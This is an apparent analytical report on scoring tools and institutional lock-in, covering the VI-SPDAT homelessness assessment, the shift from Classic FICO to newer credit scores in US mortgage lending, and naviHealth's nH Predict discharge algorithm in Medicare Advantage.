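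The queue also makes switching questionnaires harder, because an 8 on one does not mean the same as an 8 on another. Suppose 5,000 people are waiting and a new interview takes 45 minutes, including data entry. Reassessing everyone would take 3,750 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time staff, and some people would be hard to find. Until the staff finished, they would have to compare people scored on two different scales.

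OneHome, which coordinates homeless services in metropolitan Denver, avoided this problem by changing less. Its changes mainly concerned clients' preferences and eligibility, and its *Changes to the VI-SPDAT* told staff to update old assessments instead of interviewing everyone again. OneHome's *How to Administer an Assessment for the Coordinated Entry Process* said staff could not change the VI-SPDAT's questions because OrgCode owned them, and would keep asking those questions while the community created a fairer alternative.

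In August 2022, Moses and Oliva saw no replacement that everyone could adopt immediately. OrgCode's decision left many Canadian communities asking what to do next, according to the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness' *Triage and Assessment Tools*.

Nobody appears to have counted users nationally since OrgCode's announcement. By 2015, communities in at least 39 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the tool, and more than a quarter of about 400 regional bodies reported using it. CESTTRR considers that share an undercount because reporting was voluntary. Some places kept using the tool after OrgCode stopped supporting it. Napa County, California, for example, issued a staff guide to it of more than 30 pages in April 2025.

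### A flawed tool or no tool

Communities also had a reason to keep the VI-SPDAT that was unrelated to the cost of switching. Moses and Oliva, writing for the National Alliance to End Homelessness, warn that when caseworkers have complete discretion, a person's chance of getting housing can depend largely on which caseworker they get. Untrained staff without rules may also act on their prejudices. According to KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing*, the scoring system in Los Angeles was a reaction to an approach that favored whoever could best navigate the bureaucracy.

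CESTTRR suggests that even a score barely more accurate than chance may be better than no tool. The project did not test this, because it compared the scores with chance and with statistical models but not with caseworkers' unaided judgment. If the scores are almost random, a lottery would be about as accurate, would not favor any race and would not require intrusive questions. But a lottery would not meet HUD's requirement to put the most vulnerable people first.

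A better argument for a common tool is that outsiders can check it. Researchers found the racial gap because thousands of people had answered the same questions and the data systems had kept their scores. Caseworkers who each use their own criteria may be just as biased without leaving comparable evidence.

Communities can also assess people without scoring them. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a city that avoided tools like the VI-SPDAT because the people it consulted considered them biased. Its staff assess needs continually as they get to know their clients. This gives clients time to disclose sensitive problems, but it requires enough staff to build those relationships.

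### Replacing it in Los Angeles

The replacement process in Los Angeles began in December 2018, two years before OrgCode's announcement, when a committee on Black homelessness called for research into the tool. The research lasted from March 2020 to May 2023. Foundations helped pay for it, but the total cost is unclear. An advisory board that included people who had been homeless helped rewrite the questions and define vulnerability. Eighteen case managers then tested the result with 49 clients.

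The new questionnaire has 19 questions. A statistical procedure had selected only nine, but community members wanted others back. Being detained by law enforcement for more than 24 hours in the past six months now adds 5 points, more than any other answer, partly because jail bookings are among the adverse events the score predicts.

| | VI-SPDAT | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a person with an adverse event above one without | 54% | 60% |
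| Share of the top-scoring tenth who had an adverse event | 49% | 57% |
| Extra share of vulnerable Black people missed, compared with white people | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Extra share of vulnerable Latino people missed, compared with white people | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

The revised tool is much fairer by this measure but only somewhat more accurate. Optimizing for accuracy alone would have raised the first figure to 64 percent, but the researchers gave up some of that gain to narrow the racial gaps. They calculated these results by reweighting answers to the old questions, so the results do not show how well the reworded questions work.

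Route Fifty's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Unhoused Black and Latino People* (2023) reports that in March 2023 the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) planned to stop using the VI-SPDAT but still relied on it because no replacement was available. In the meantime, LAHSA stopped putting the highest scores first and allowed anyone with a score of 8 or higher to receive priority, depending on other factors, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024). People could keep their old scores.

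This was an easy way to reduce the tool's influence, because staff did not have to interview anyone again. It also left most of the selection to the other factors. In the data CESTTRR studied, more than 60 percent of the people assessed had scored high enough for priority, but no more than 12 percent received permanent supportive housing within two years.

By April 2026, staff could attend day-long training in the new questionnaire, now called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, according to a notice for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). This was more than seven years after the committee's request, although the pandemic disrupted some of the work. King County had removed the VI-SPDAT much faster, so Los Angeles's delay also reflects its decision to develop and test its own replacement.

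It is unclear what happened to people's old scores when Los Angeles introduced the new tool. The agency could recalculate them from the old answers, as the researchers had done. But the researchers expected the new wording and interview methods to draw out more complete answers, which would raise scores. People with recalculated scores could then rank below equally vulnerable people who had a new interview.

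On June 11, 2026, HUD announced that it would immediately suspend all funding to LAHSA and the regional body for Los Angeles. LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026) counts 11,423 people who were receiving housing, shelter or other services through that funding. If the suspension goes ahead, some of them could return to the queue, with less housing available for everyone in it.

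## Credit scores in US mortgage lending

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to fall behind on debts. US mortgage lenders use credit scores to decide whom to approve and what to charge. Many then sell the loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that turn mortgages into securities for investors. For nearly 30 years, both companies accepted scores from only one model, Classic FICO, which belongs to the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO).

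A mortgage lender was less free to change credit score models on its own than a city was to drop the VI-SPDAT, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not buy a loan scored with any model other than Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two successors in October 2022. One became available to all lenders in September 2026, and the other is due to follow in September 2028.

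### One loan from application to sale

Suppose a couple borrows $400,000, or 80 percent of the home's value, to buy a $500,000 house. The lender orders a "tri-merge" credit report, which combines the files of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and includes a score from each. According to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), the lender takes each borrower's middle score and uses the lower of the two. If the wife's scores are 761, 752 and 740 and the husband's are 748, 739 and 731, the loan's score is 739.

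The lender then enters the application into an automated underwriting program, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The program uses the credit report, income, debts and down payment to produce a recommendation on whether the loan qualifies for sale. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae also required a score of at least 620 for loans submitted to Desktop Underwriter. According to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, dropping the minimum could help people with short credit histories whose only option had been a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). FHA borrowers pay for insurance for the life of the loan, while private mortgage insurance ends once the debt falls to 78 percent of the home's value.

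The score still affects the price of a loan when there is no minimum score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge the lender an upfront fee based on the score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and other features. For a loan with no score, they charge the fee that applies to the lowest scores.

If the couple had borrowed $450,000, they would normally have needed private mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss if a borrower with a small down payment defaults. The amount that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require insurers to hold in reserve also depends on the credit score. Freddie Mac's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) added separate factors for loans with the newer VantageScore 4.0.

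When the lender sells the loan, it reports the score in a standard data file. Investors then see the score in disclosures for mortgage securities and for credit risk transfers, deals in which investors agree to bear some of the losses from defaults. By then, at least five organizations may have used the 739 score, and none of them can change it without affecting the others.

### A difference of one point

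Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) lists the fees by credit score band, with most bands 20 points wide. The table applies the Classic FICO grid of September 9, 2026, to three borrowers who each borrow $400,000 for 30 years to buy a $500,000 home.

| Score | Fee rate | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 740 | 0.875% | $3,500 |
| 739 | 1.250% | $5,000 |
| 720 | 1.250% | $5,000 |

The lender pays $1,500 more for the borrower with 739 than for the borrower with 740, although their risk is almost the same. It pays the same fee for the borrower with 720 as for the one with 739. Lenders usually pass the fee on through a higher interest rate or higher closing costs. The couple in the example pays the higher rate because of the husband's score. The wife could avoid it by applying alone if her income were high enough.

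An underwriter may be certain that a borrower with a credit score of 739 is as safe as one with 740, but cannot change the fee. The lender would have to give up $1,500 to treat them equally. Fannie Mae waives these fees for some loans, including those to first-time buyers with incomes at or below the area median.

### Approving a borrower against the score

Lenders can also set their own minimum scores. An override means approving someone below the minimum or refusing someone above it for reasons the score does not reflect. For example, an applicant might have a low score because of medical debts from one illness, but have a steady income and large savings. A lender typically asks the loan officer to write down the reasons for an override and has a more senior employee review the file.

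If Desktop Underwriter does not approve a loan, the lender can have a person assess it under Fannie Mae's rules for manual underwriting. These rules still include minimum credit scores, which the software no longer applies. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists a revision, effective February 22, 2027, that makes the minimums more consistent across loan types but keeps them.

A lender that approves a loan outside these rules has to keep it or find another buyer. Keeping it ties up money the lender could have lent again and leaves the lender with the loss if the borrower defaults. If Fannie Mae buys the loan and later finds that it broke the rules, Fannie Mae can require the lender to buy it back. The lender bears most of these costs, so its managers have a reason to discourage overrides even when they trust the loan officer.

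Federal bank examiners, by contrast, look at overrides because discretion can hide discrimination. Their agencies' *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) list warning signs, including unclear rules for exceptions, files that do not explain why staff overrode a score, and a high rate of overrides. Examiners may then compare the files of similar applicants of different races to see who received an exception or help with a weak application.

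*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) documented the problem using detailed data on applications from 1990. Lenders refused 28 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants. They would have refused about 20 percent of white applicants with the same financial, property and personal characteristics. Most applicants had some flaw in their record, so lenders could often excuse a flaw for one and not another. Critics have questioned the quality of the data and whether the study accounted for everything lenders considered, but the results help explain why examiners want exceptions in writing.

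A lender's total override rate can hide a racial difference in who gets exceptions. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black applicants have similar finances and fall just below a lender's minimum score. The lender approves 20 of the white applicants and 8 of the Black applicants. Each of the 28 files may contain a sensible reason for the exception, and the overall rate of 14 percent doesn't show the difference between the groups. Someone would find the problem only by comparing the two groups and reading the files of the applicants who did not get an exception.

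However, the procedures treat a high override rate as a warning sign in itself, so a lender can reduce its exposure by refusing all exceptions. That would eliminate the gap in the example but also harm the 8 Black applicants who had received an exception. Monitoring the difference between groups gives lenders less reason to stop making justified exceptions than monitoring the total override rate does.

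Federal policy on discrimination narrowed in 2025. After an executive order in April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another without enough justification. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Treating similar applicants differently because of race, the main concern with overrides, remains illegal. The change matters more for the minimum score, which can exclude one group more often even when a lender never makes an exception.

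When lenders refuse an applicant, the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also require them to give the main underlying reasons, such as recent missed payments. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. US rules therefore focus on the lender's decision, whereas under the European Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, calculating the score can itself count as a decision.

### Loan officers who re-entered the data

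A bank can forbid all overrides, but its employees may still find ways to use discretion. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), using about 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2010. Loan officers entered the applicant's information, and the bank's software calculated a rating. The bank approved or refused the loan according to a cut-off, which the officers could not override. But they could change the information and request another rating, and their pay depended partly on how much they lent.

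The bank recorded each attempt, so the researchers could see what officers did after an application failed. They compared applications whose first rating fell just short of the cut-off with those that just passed. The applicants were similar, but officers made more attempts when the first rating failed. When the bank tightened the cut-off during the study, officers also began making more attempts for applicants whose ratings would have passed before but now led to a refusal.

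Some of these changes may have corrected honest mistakes, such as a missing source of income. But loans that had needed more attempts were more likely to default. This suggests that officers were also entering misleading information to get loans approved, since corrections alone should have made the rating more accurate.

This is stronger evidence of input adjustment than the interviews from Polish job centers and Allegheny County, because the bank's system recorded the changes and the researchers could see which loans defaulted. The bank's override rate was zero, so a manager who looked only at overrides would have missed the problem. The result may depend on how the bank paid its staff, since officers who earned nothing extra from lending more would have had less reason to keep adjusting the inputs.

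US mortgage officers cannot edit a credit bureau's score, but they enter income, debts and assets into underwriting software and can change those entries and resubmit the application. Lenders can limit abuse of this by checking the entries against pay slips and bank statements, and by reviewing loans that passed only after several submissions.

### From Classic FICO to its successors

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began encouraging lenders to use FICO scores in 1995. A common score helped them compare loans from thousands of lenders, and it gave investors a simple measure of risk. The first attempt to modernize the requirement began in 2014. Most of the later dates come from FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), and the targets for 2027 and 2028 come from Once's *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (2026).

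| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | Congress requires a process for approving other score models |
| August 2019 | FHFA publishes the rule for that process |
| October 2022 | FHFA approves FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 |
| January 2025 | FHFA drops its target of late 2025 for using them |
| July 2025 | FHFA decides that lenders may choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 |
| April 2026 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac open VantageScore 4.0 to selected lenders |
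| September 2026 | They open it to all their approved lenders |
| December 2027 | Target for the first FICO 10T loans |
| September 2028 | Target for opening FICO 10T to all lenders |

The Credit Score Competition Act required a process for testing new models but did not require Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to adopt one. FHFA stopped its earlier review in July 2018 to write the necessary rule, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac invited applications in February 2020. More than four years passed between the law and the approvals, and almost four more before all lenders could use VantageScore 4.0.

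Both new models use *trended data*, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, whereas Classic FICO uses a snapshot. The new models can also consider rent payments. FHFA says they predict defaults better than Classic FICO. Better predictions could improve pricing more than they improve approval decisions, because Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting programs already consider trended data and rent payments when these are available.

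The long delay after October 2022 fits the definition of lock-in better than most of the cases so far. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tested two alternatives, and FHFA had approved both and considered them more accurate, but lenders still had to use the old model. The delay was not necessarily a mistake, since a rushed change could have disrupted a market worth trillions of dollars.

### Who had to change what

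Under the 2022 plan, lenders would have had to deliver both new scores, when available, with every loan. HousingWire reports in *2025 Housing Market Forecast* that the original target was the first quarter of 2024, but concerns from the industry and members of Congress delayed it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac surveyed the industry in 2023 and received almost 1,000 responses. Respondents commented on the timetable, coordination between federal agencies and the need for data on how the new scores had performed.

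| Organization | What depends on the score | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Eligibility, fees and loan files | Rulebooks, underwriting programs, price grids and delivery systems |
| Lenders | Approval, pricing and sale | Orders for credit reports, loan software, staff instructions and sale data |
| Software companies | Programs that lenders use | Data fields and connections to other systems |
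| Companies that buy loans from smaller lenders | Their own prices and purchase rules | Price grids and purchase rules |
| Mortgage insurers | Reserves and eligibility | Reserve calculations and data standards |
| Investors and rating firms | Forecasts of defaults | Disclosure files, models and rating policies |

Many of these changes were small, but they had to happen in the right order. A lender could not sell a VantageScore loan until Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could receive it, and those two companies needed investors who knew how to value it. In June 2026, for example, Pennymac, which buys loans from other lenders, added VantageScore to its price grids but called this "a structure update only" because it had not yet decided when to accept such loans (*Updates to Conventional LLPAs*, 2026).

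Investors faced the hardest problem because they had decades of experience with how loans at a given Classic FICO score performed, and a 740 from another model did not necessarily represent the same risk. To compare the models, they needed the scores that the other model would have given past borrowers, along with a record of who had defaulted. Homeless services had a similar problem when a new questionnaire scored people on a different scale.

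In July 2024, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 data for tens of millions of loans going back to April 2013, the earliest date for which all three bureaus had reliable trended data. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FICO did not agree on terms for publishing the FICO 10T data until December 2025, more than three years after the model was approved. National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* quotes FICO calling the agreement "a key milestone". The FICO 10T data came out in July 2026 and covers loans from April 2013 to September 2025.

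FICO's incentives may have contributed to the delay, because it earned money from Classic FICO whether or not FICO 10T came into use. But publishing the data also required processing and testing, and it is unclear how much of the delay came from negotiations.

Other organizations were still adjusting in 2026. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that firms in the securities market were comparing the new scores with Classic FICO or setting interim rating policies while waiting for more data. *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the body that maintains the mortgage industry's data standards updated its guide for mortgage insurers that summer. Investors also needed new disclosures. Freddie Mac (2025) announced that it would rename the score fields in its files on mortgage securities, and Fannie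 Mae's credit risk transfer files could show either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 from October 26, 2026 (Fannie Mae, 2026).

### How FHFA made the change smaller

In July 2025, FHFA dropped its plan to introduce both new scores together and let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. Lenders no longer had to wait for FICO 10T and could switch when they were ready, or not at all.

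The new plan reused much of the old system. Lenders still order reports from all three bureaus and calculate the loan's score in the same way. In 2023, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published a data format that could hold several scores for one loan, but they set that feature aside. According to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026), the lender instead enters a VantageScore where the Classic FICO score would have gone and adds a code to identify it. The scores for all borrowers on a loan must come from the same model.

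About 50 lenders took part in a pilot of VantageScore 4.0 that began on May 1, 2026. Mortgages using the score came to account for more than 9 percent of those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitized during the pilot, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). In September, FHFA director Bill Pulte ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to open the pilot to all lenders.

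Liebowitz and Margolis argued that markets should correct lock-in because somebody can profit from backing a better option. The three credit bureaus tried this with VantageScore, which they jointly own. They were wealthy and already supplied data to every lender, but they could not win over individual lenders as long as the two main buyers of mortgages accepted only Classic FICO. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is more persuasive for lenders that keep their loans, since they could use any score they liked.

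The case also differs from Arthur's model, in which one technology gets ahead through many separate choices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac imposed the standard, so a decision by their regulator could loosen it. But that decision alone could not update the software, insurance rules and investors' models built around Classic FICO.

### Choosing the better score

A lender can get both scores from the underwriting programs and decide which to use for each loan. The two scores can differ widely. Desmond Smith of United Wholesale Mortgage told a trade publication that the company had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. On the $400,000 loan in the earlier example, a borrower would pay 2.25 percent, or $9,000, with a score of 642 and 1.375 percent, or $5,500, with a score of 708.

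Until October 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee, so the 708 would have counted as 688, with a fee of $7,000. Pulte had said having two grids "makes zero sense". For loans settled from October 1, both scores use the same grid without the reduction.

A single grid is simple, but the choice between scores can make borrowers look safer than they are. Suppose two equally risky borrowers each take out a $400,000 loan on a $500,000 house, and the two models are equally accurate on average.

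| | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Fee using Classic FICO | Fee using the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First borrower | 690 | 710 | $7,000 | $5,500 |
| Second borrower | 710 | 690 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Total | | | $12,500 | $11,000 |

Using only VantageScore would also bring in $12,500. When the lender picks the higher score each time, Fannie Mae collects $1,500 less for the same risk. The earlier 20-point reduction would have prevented this loss in the example by counting the first borrower's 710 as 690. It would also have made VantageScore a poor choice for many borrowers, which would have slowed its adoption.

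Lenders can legally choose which scoring model to use, and they disclose their choice, whereas the loan officers in Berg, Puri and Rocholl's study entered misleading data. But the choice creates a similar statistical problem, because the lender gets a second chance to pass a cutoff and reports only the better result. FHFA says that it and the two companies will assess the risks and respond as needed.

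One possible response is to raise fees. In the opinion piece *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice*, Rossi (2026) used 200,000 loans to examine where lenders would get the best price. He found that higher fees could move borrowers with scores between 660 and 740 to FHA loans, and those with scores of 760 or more to private securities. Letting lenders choose which score to use could therefore raise costs even for borrowers whose own lender never changed scores.

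### Lenders, score companies and the old score

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, supported competition between scores and wanted every lender to have access to the new models, according to its *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. Some large lenders moved quickly. Rocket Mortgage planned to make VantageScore 4.0 its preferred score for eligible loans it makes directly to consumers. It put the average saving in closing costs at $1,600, but that average excludes everyone who saved nothing.

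Others were more cautious. *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) reports that an industry veteran of 44 years warned of friction for lenders and said VantageScore would take a long time to become standard. Pennymac accepts VantageScore loans from other lenders only if the credit report also includes Classic FICO scores for all borrowers, so those lenders still need Classic FICO even when VantageScore determines the price.

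Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37 percent of the conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter in September 2026 included a VantageScore 4.0 score. This shows fast adoption, but it doesn't mean that 37 percent of lending had left Classic FICO, because an application can include both scores and not every application becomes a loan.

VantageScore says its model can score 33 million more people than traditional models, which matters most to people with little credit history. FICO argues that the release of historical data lets lenders and investors test FICO 10T for themselves. More than 70 lenders had signed up for FICO 10T by July 2026, even though Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not yet accept it. FHA will accept both new scores on applications that receive a case number on or after January 1, 2027.

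Some borrowers are better off with the old model. Ali Ault, a loan originator for 23 years, said that people with long and detailed credit histories can score lower under VantageScore 4.0 than under Classic FICO. For now, their lender can use Classic FICO instead. They would lose that option if FHFA retired Classic FICO without an alternative that treated them equally well.

FHFA expected competition to reduce costs as well as improve predictions, and its *VantageScore 4.0 Implementation FAQ* mentions lower closing costs. Pulte accused FICO of raising its price per score by 1,800 percent since 2020. In October 2026, FICO said it would keep its wholesale price at $10 for lenders and brokers in its main program, which covers Classic FICO and FICO 10T. If Pulte's figure refers to that price, a score would have cost about 53 cents in 2020.

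The score is only part of what a lender pays for a credit report. Brokers reported in January 2026 that a tri-merge report, which combines data from the three credit bureaus, cost more than $200. Even if the lender paid $10 for a score from each bureau, the scores would account for only $30 of that. The rest goes mainly to the bureaus, which own VantageScore, and to the companies that combine their data. A lender that gives up FICO still has to buy reports from all three bureaus.

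The Mortgage Bankers Association wants FHFA to require only one credit score for borrowers who score 700 or higher. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, says the three-bureau report is "critical to the safety and soundness of the mortgage industry". FHFA approved two-bureau reports in October 2022, on the same day it approved the new models, but by late 2026 lenders still could not use two-bureau reports for loans they sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

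FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO but has not set a date. Meanwhile, the score companies keep developing new models. VantageScore released version 5.0 in the summer of 2026, before most lenders could use version 4.0 for loans they sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

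## Predicted lengths of stay in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer administers their coverage and receives a set payment from the government for each member. About 54 percent of members have chosen it, according to the Star Tribune's *Why UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage program is under attack*.

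The largest of these insurers belongs to UnitedHealth Group. Another UnitedHealth company, naviHealth, uses an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after they leave the hospital. naviHealth also judged some of its employees partly by how closely patients' actual stays matched the estimates, and employees who departed from the predictions too often risked losing their jobs.

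### How nH Predict sets a date

Medicare Advantage plans have to cover almost everything that traditional Medicare covers. Traditional Medicare mostly reviews care after the patient has received it, while Medicare Advantage insurers often require *prior authorization*, or approval in advance. Because the government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, they gain when a patient gets less care, even if the patient needs more.

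Much of this money goes to *post-acute care*, treatment after a hospital stay for something like a stroke or a broken hip. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) calculates that traditional Medicare paid an average of $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 and $1,907 for 30 days of care at home.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series, available in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into naviHealth's software. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients, estimates how many days the new patient will stay, and gives a target discharge date.

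The predicted discharge date works as a recommendation to stop paying on that day, so overriding it means paying for longer. The case manager can ask for more days or recommend a denial, and a physician at naviHealth makes the final decision.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, the naviHealth client Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

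Some patients need more time than the average. Past stays were sometimes short because the patient ran out of money or had family at home to help, so they are an imperfect measure of medical need. NaviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

### From 3 percent to 1 percent

In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' nursing home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm had projected. For 2023, it lowered the margin to less than 1 percent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

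One case manager had 27 patients, and Ross and Herman saw the software's projection for one of them, which was 17 days. If it projected 17 days for all 27, the total would be 459 days. The 3 percent target would allow about 14 extra days for the whole group, and the 1 percent target fewer than 5. A nursing home association told the Senate about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days past the projected date. Approving 16 extra days for one of the 27 patients would exceed either target unless others left before their projected dates.

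Chance alone would also cause many misses. If the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days, the total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days. A case manager who gave everyone exactly the right amount of care would miss the 3 percent target about 37 percent of the time and the 1 percent target about 46 percent of the time, and could reliably do better only by ending some stays too soon.

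The 2023 target counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If the earlier target left them out, the new one was less strict than it looks, because short stays bring down the total. But counting them also meant that a patient who got worse and went back to the hospital improved the case manager's figures.

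Former employees said that missing the target could get them disciplined and possibly fired. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was not the only reason. When other employees repeatedly sought longer stays, managers asked them whether they needed retraining.

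All of this happened without a rule against overrides. Case managers could always ask for more days, but each successful request counted against them, and Lynch and two colleagues said most requests failed anyway. naviHealth's target penalized staff even for extra days that the patient clearly needed, unlike the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

The target could also make the algorithm look more accurate than it was. If staff end stays on the projected date, recorded stays will be about as long as the algorithm predicted. Adding those records to the database would then support similar predictions for later patients.

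Some pressure to shorten stays can be justified. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The Senate report cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients with hip fractures used less post-acute care without doing worse. Several former employees found nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it. A company could use it to pick out long stays for review without setting a limit on the total.

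### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies using the tool to deny care or encouraging employees to do so. It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps families and providers plan, and says that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures and was not applied to individual patients. If an employee missed it, the spokesperson said, a supervisor would look into the reasons.

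The formal process may work as UnitedHealth describes and still depend heavily on the prediction. The case manager prepares the file that the physician sees. If the case manager has stopped asking for extensions, the physician may never learn that someone who knew the patient disagreed with the date. Two days before Walter's denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate to explain why Walter no longer qualified.

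The evidence for the pressure on staff comes from internal documents and a few former employees, most of them anonymous. It shows that the target existed, but not how many patients lost care because of it.

### Denials from 2019 to 2022

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The table gives the share of prior authorization requests that each insurer initially denied, by type of facility.

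| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

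UnitedHealthcare's denials for skilled nursing rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year. Its denial rate for all care hardly changed, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022, so the figures that insurers had to report to the government would not have shown the increase in skilled nursing denials.

These figures count requests to enter a facility, while the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. The figures therefore don't establish that nH Predict was responsible, even though UnitedHealthcare began moving its post-acute care to naviHealth in 2021. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 does describe staff using nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement", but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

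The timing and the comparison with Humana also weaken the link. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had nearly tripled by 2020, before the move. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, and its denial rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software at the time. According to minutes from April 2021, one model led to more denials, which the company attributed to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed.

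The figures therefore show that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter, but not that nH Predict was the cause. Data on when payment stopped would be a better test. If many patients lost coverage on or just after the projected date, as Walter did, and few lost it a week earlier or later, the decisions were probably based on the prediction.

The subcommittee also reported that, according to a presentation for a March 2022 meeting, CVS had put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward". This was an internal calculation, unlike New York's public claims about prevented fraud. It is weak evidence of lock-in, since a company may keep a profitable practice even when it could easily stop.

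### What successful appeals reveal

A class action complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, on the grounds that patients who appeal a denial usually win. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients appealed less than 10 percent of denied prior authorization requests in 2022, and insurers reversed the vast majority of the appealed denials. According to The Hospitalist, the complaint alleges that only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

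Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 80 of the appeals, a success rate of 80 percent. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8 percent, if the 900 that weren't appealed were all correct, to 98 percent, if they were all mistaken. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But some of the sickest patients, who may also have strong cases, are unable to appeal.

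A reversal does not always mean the first decision was unreasonable, because the provider may have sent more records in the meantime. KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care* adds that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial early, because having it overturned by an outside reviewer lowers a plan's quality rating.

The inspector general of the US health department avoided the selection problem by reviewing a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them, and found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. That is far below 90 percent, but the sample covered all types of care and many insurers, so the figure is not an error rate for nH Predict.

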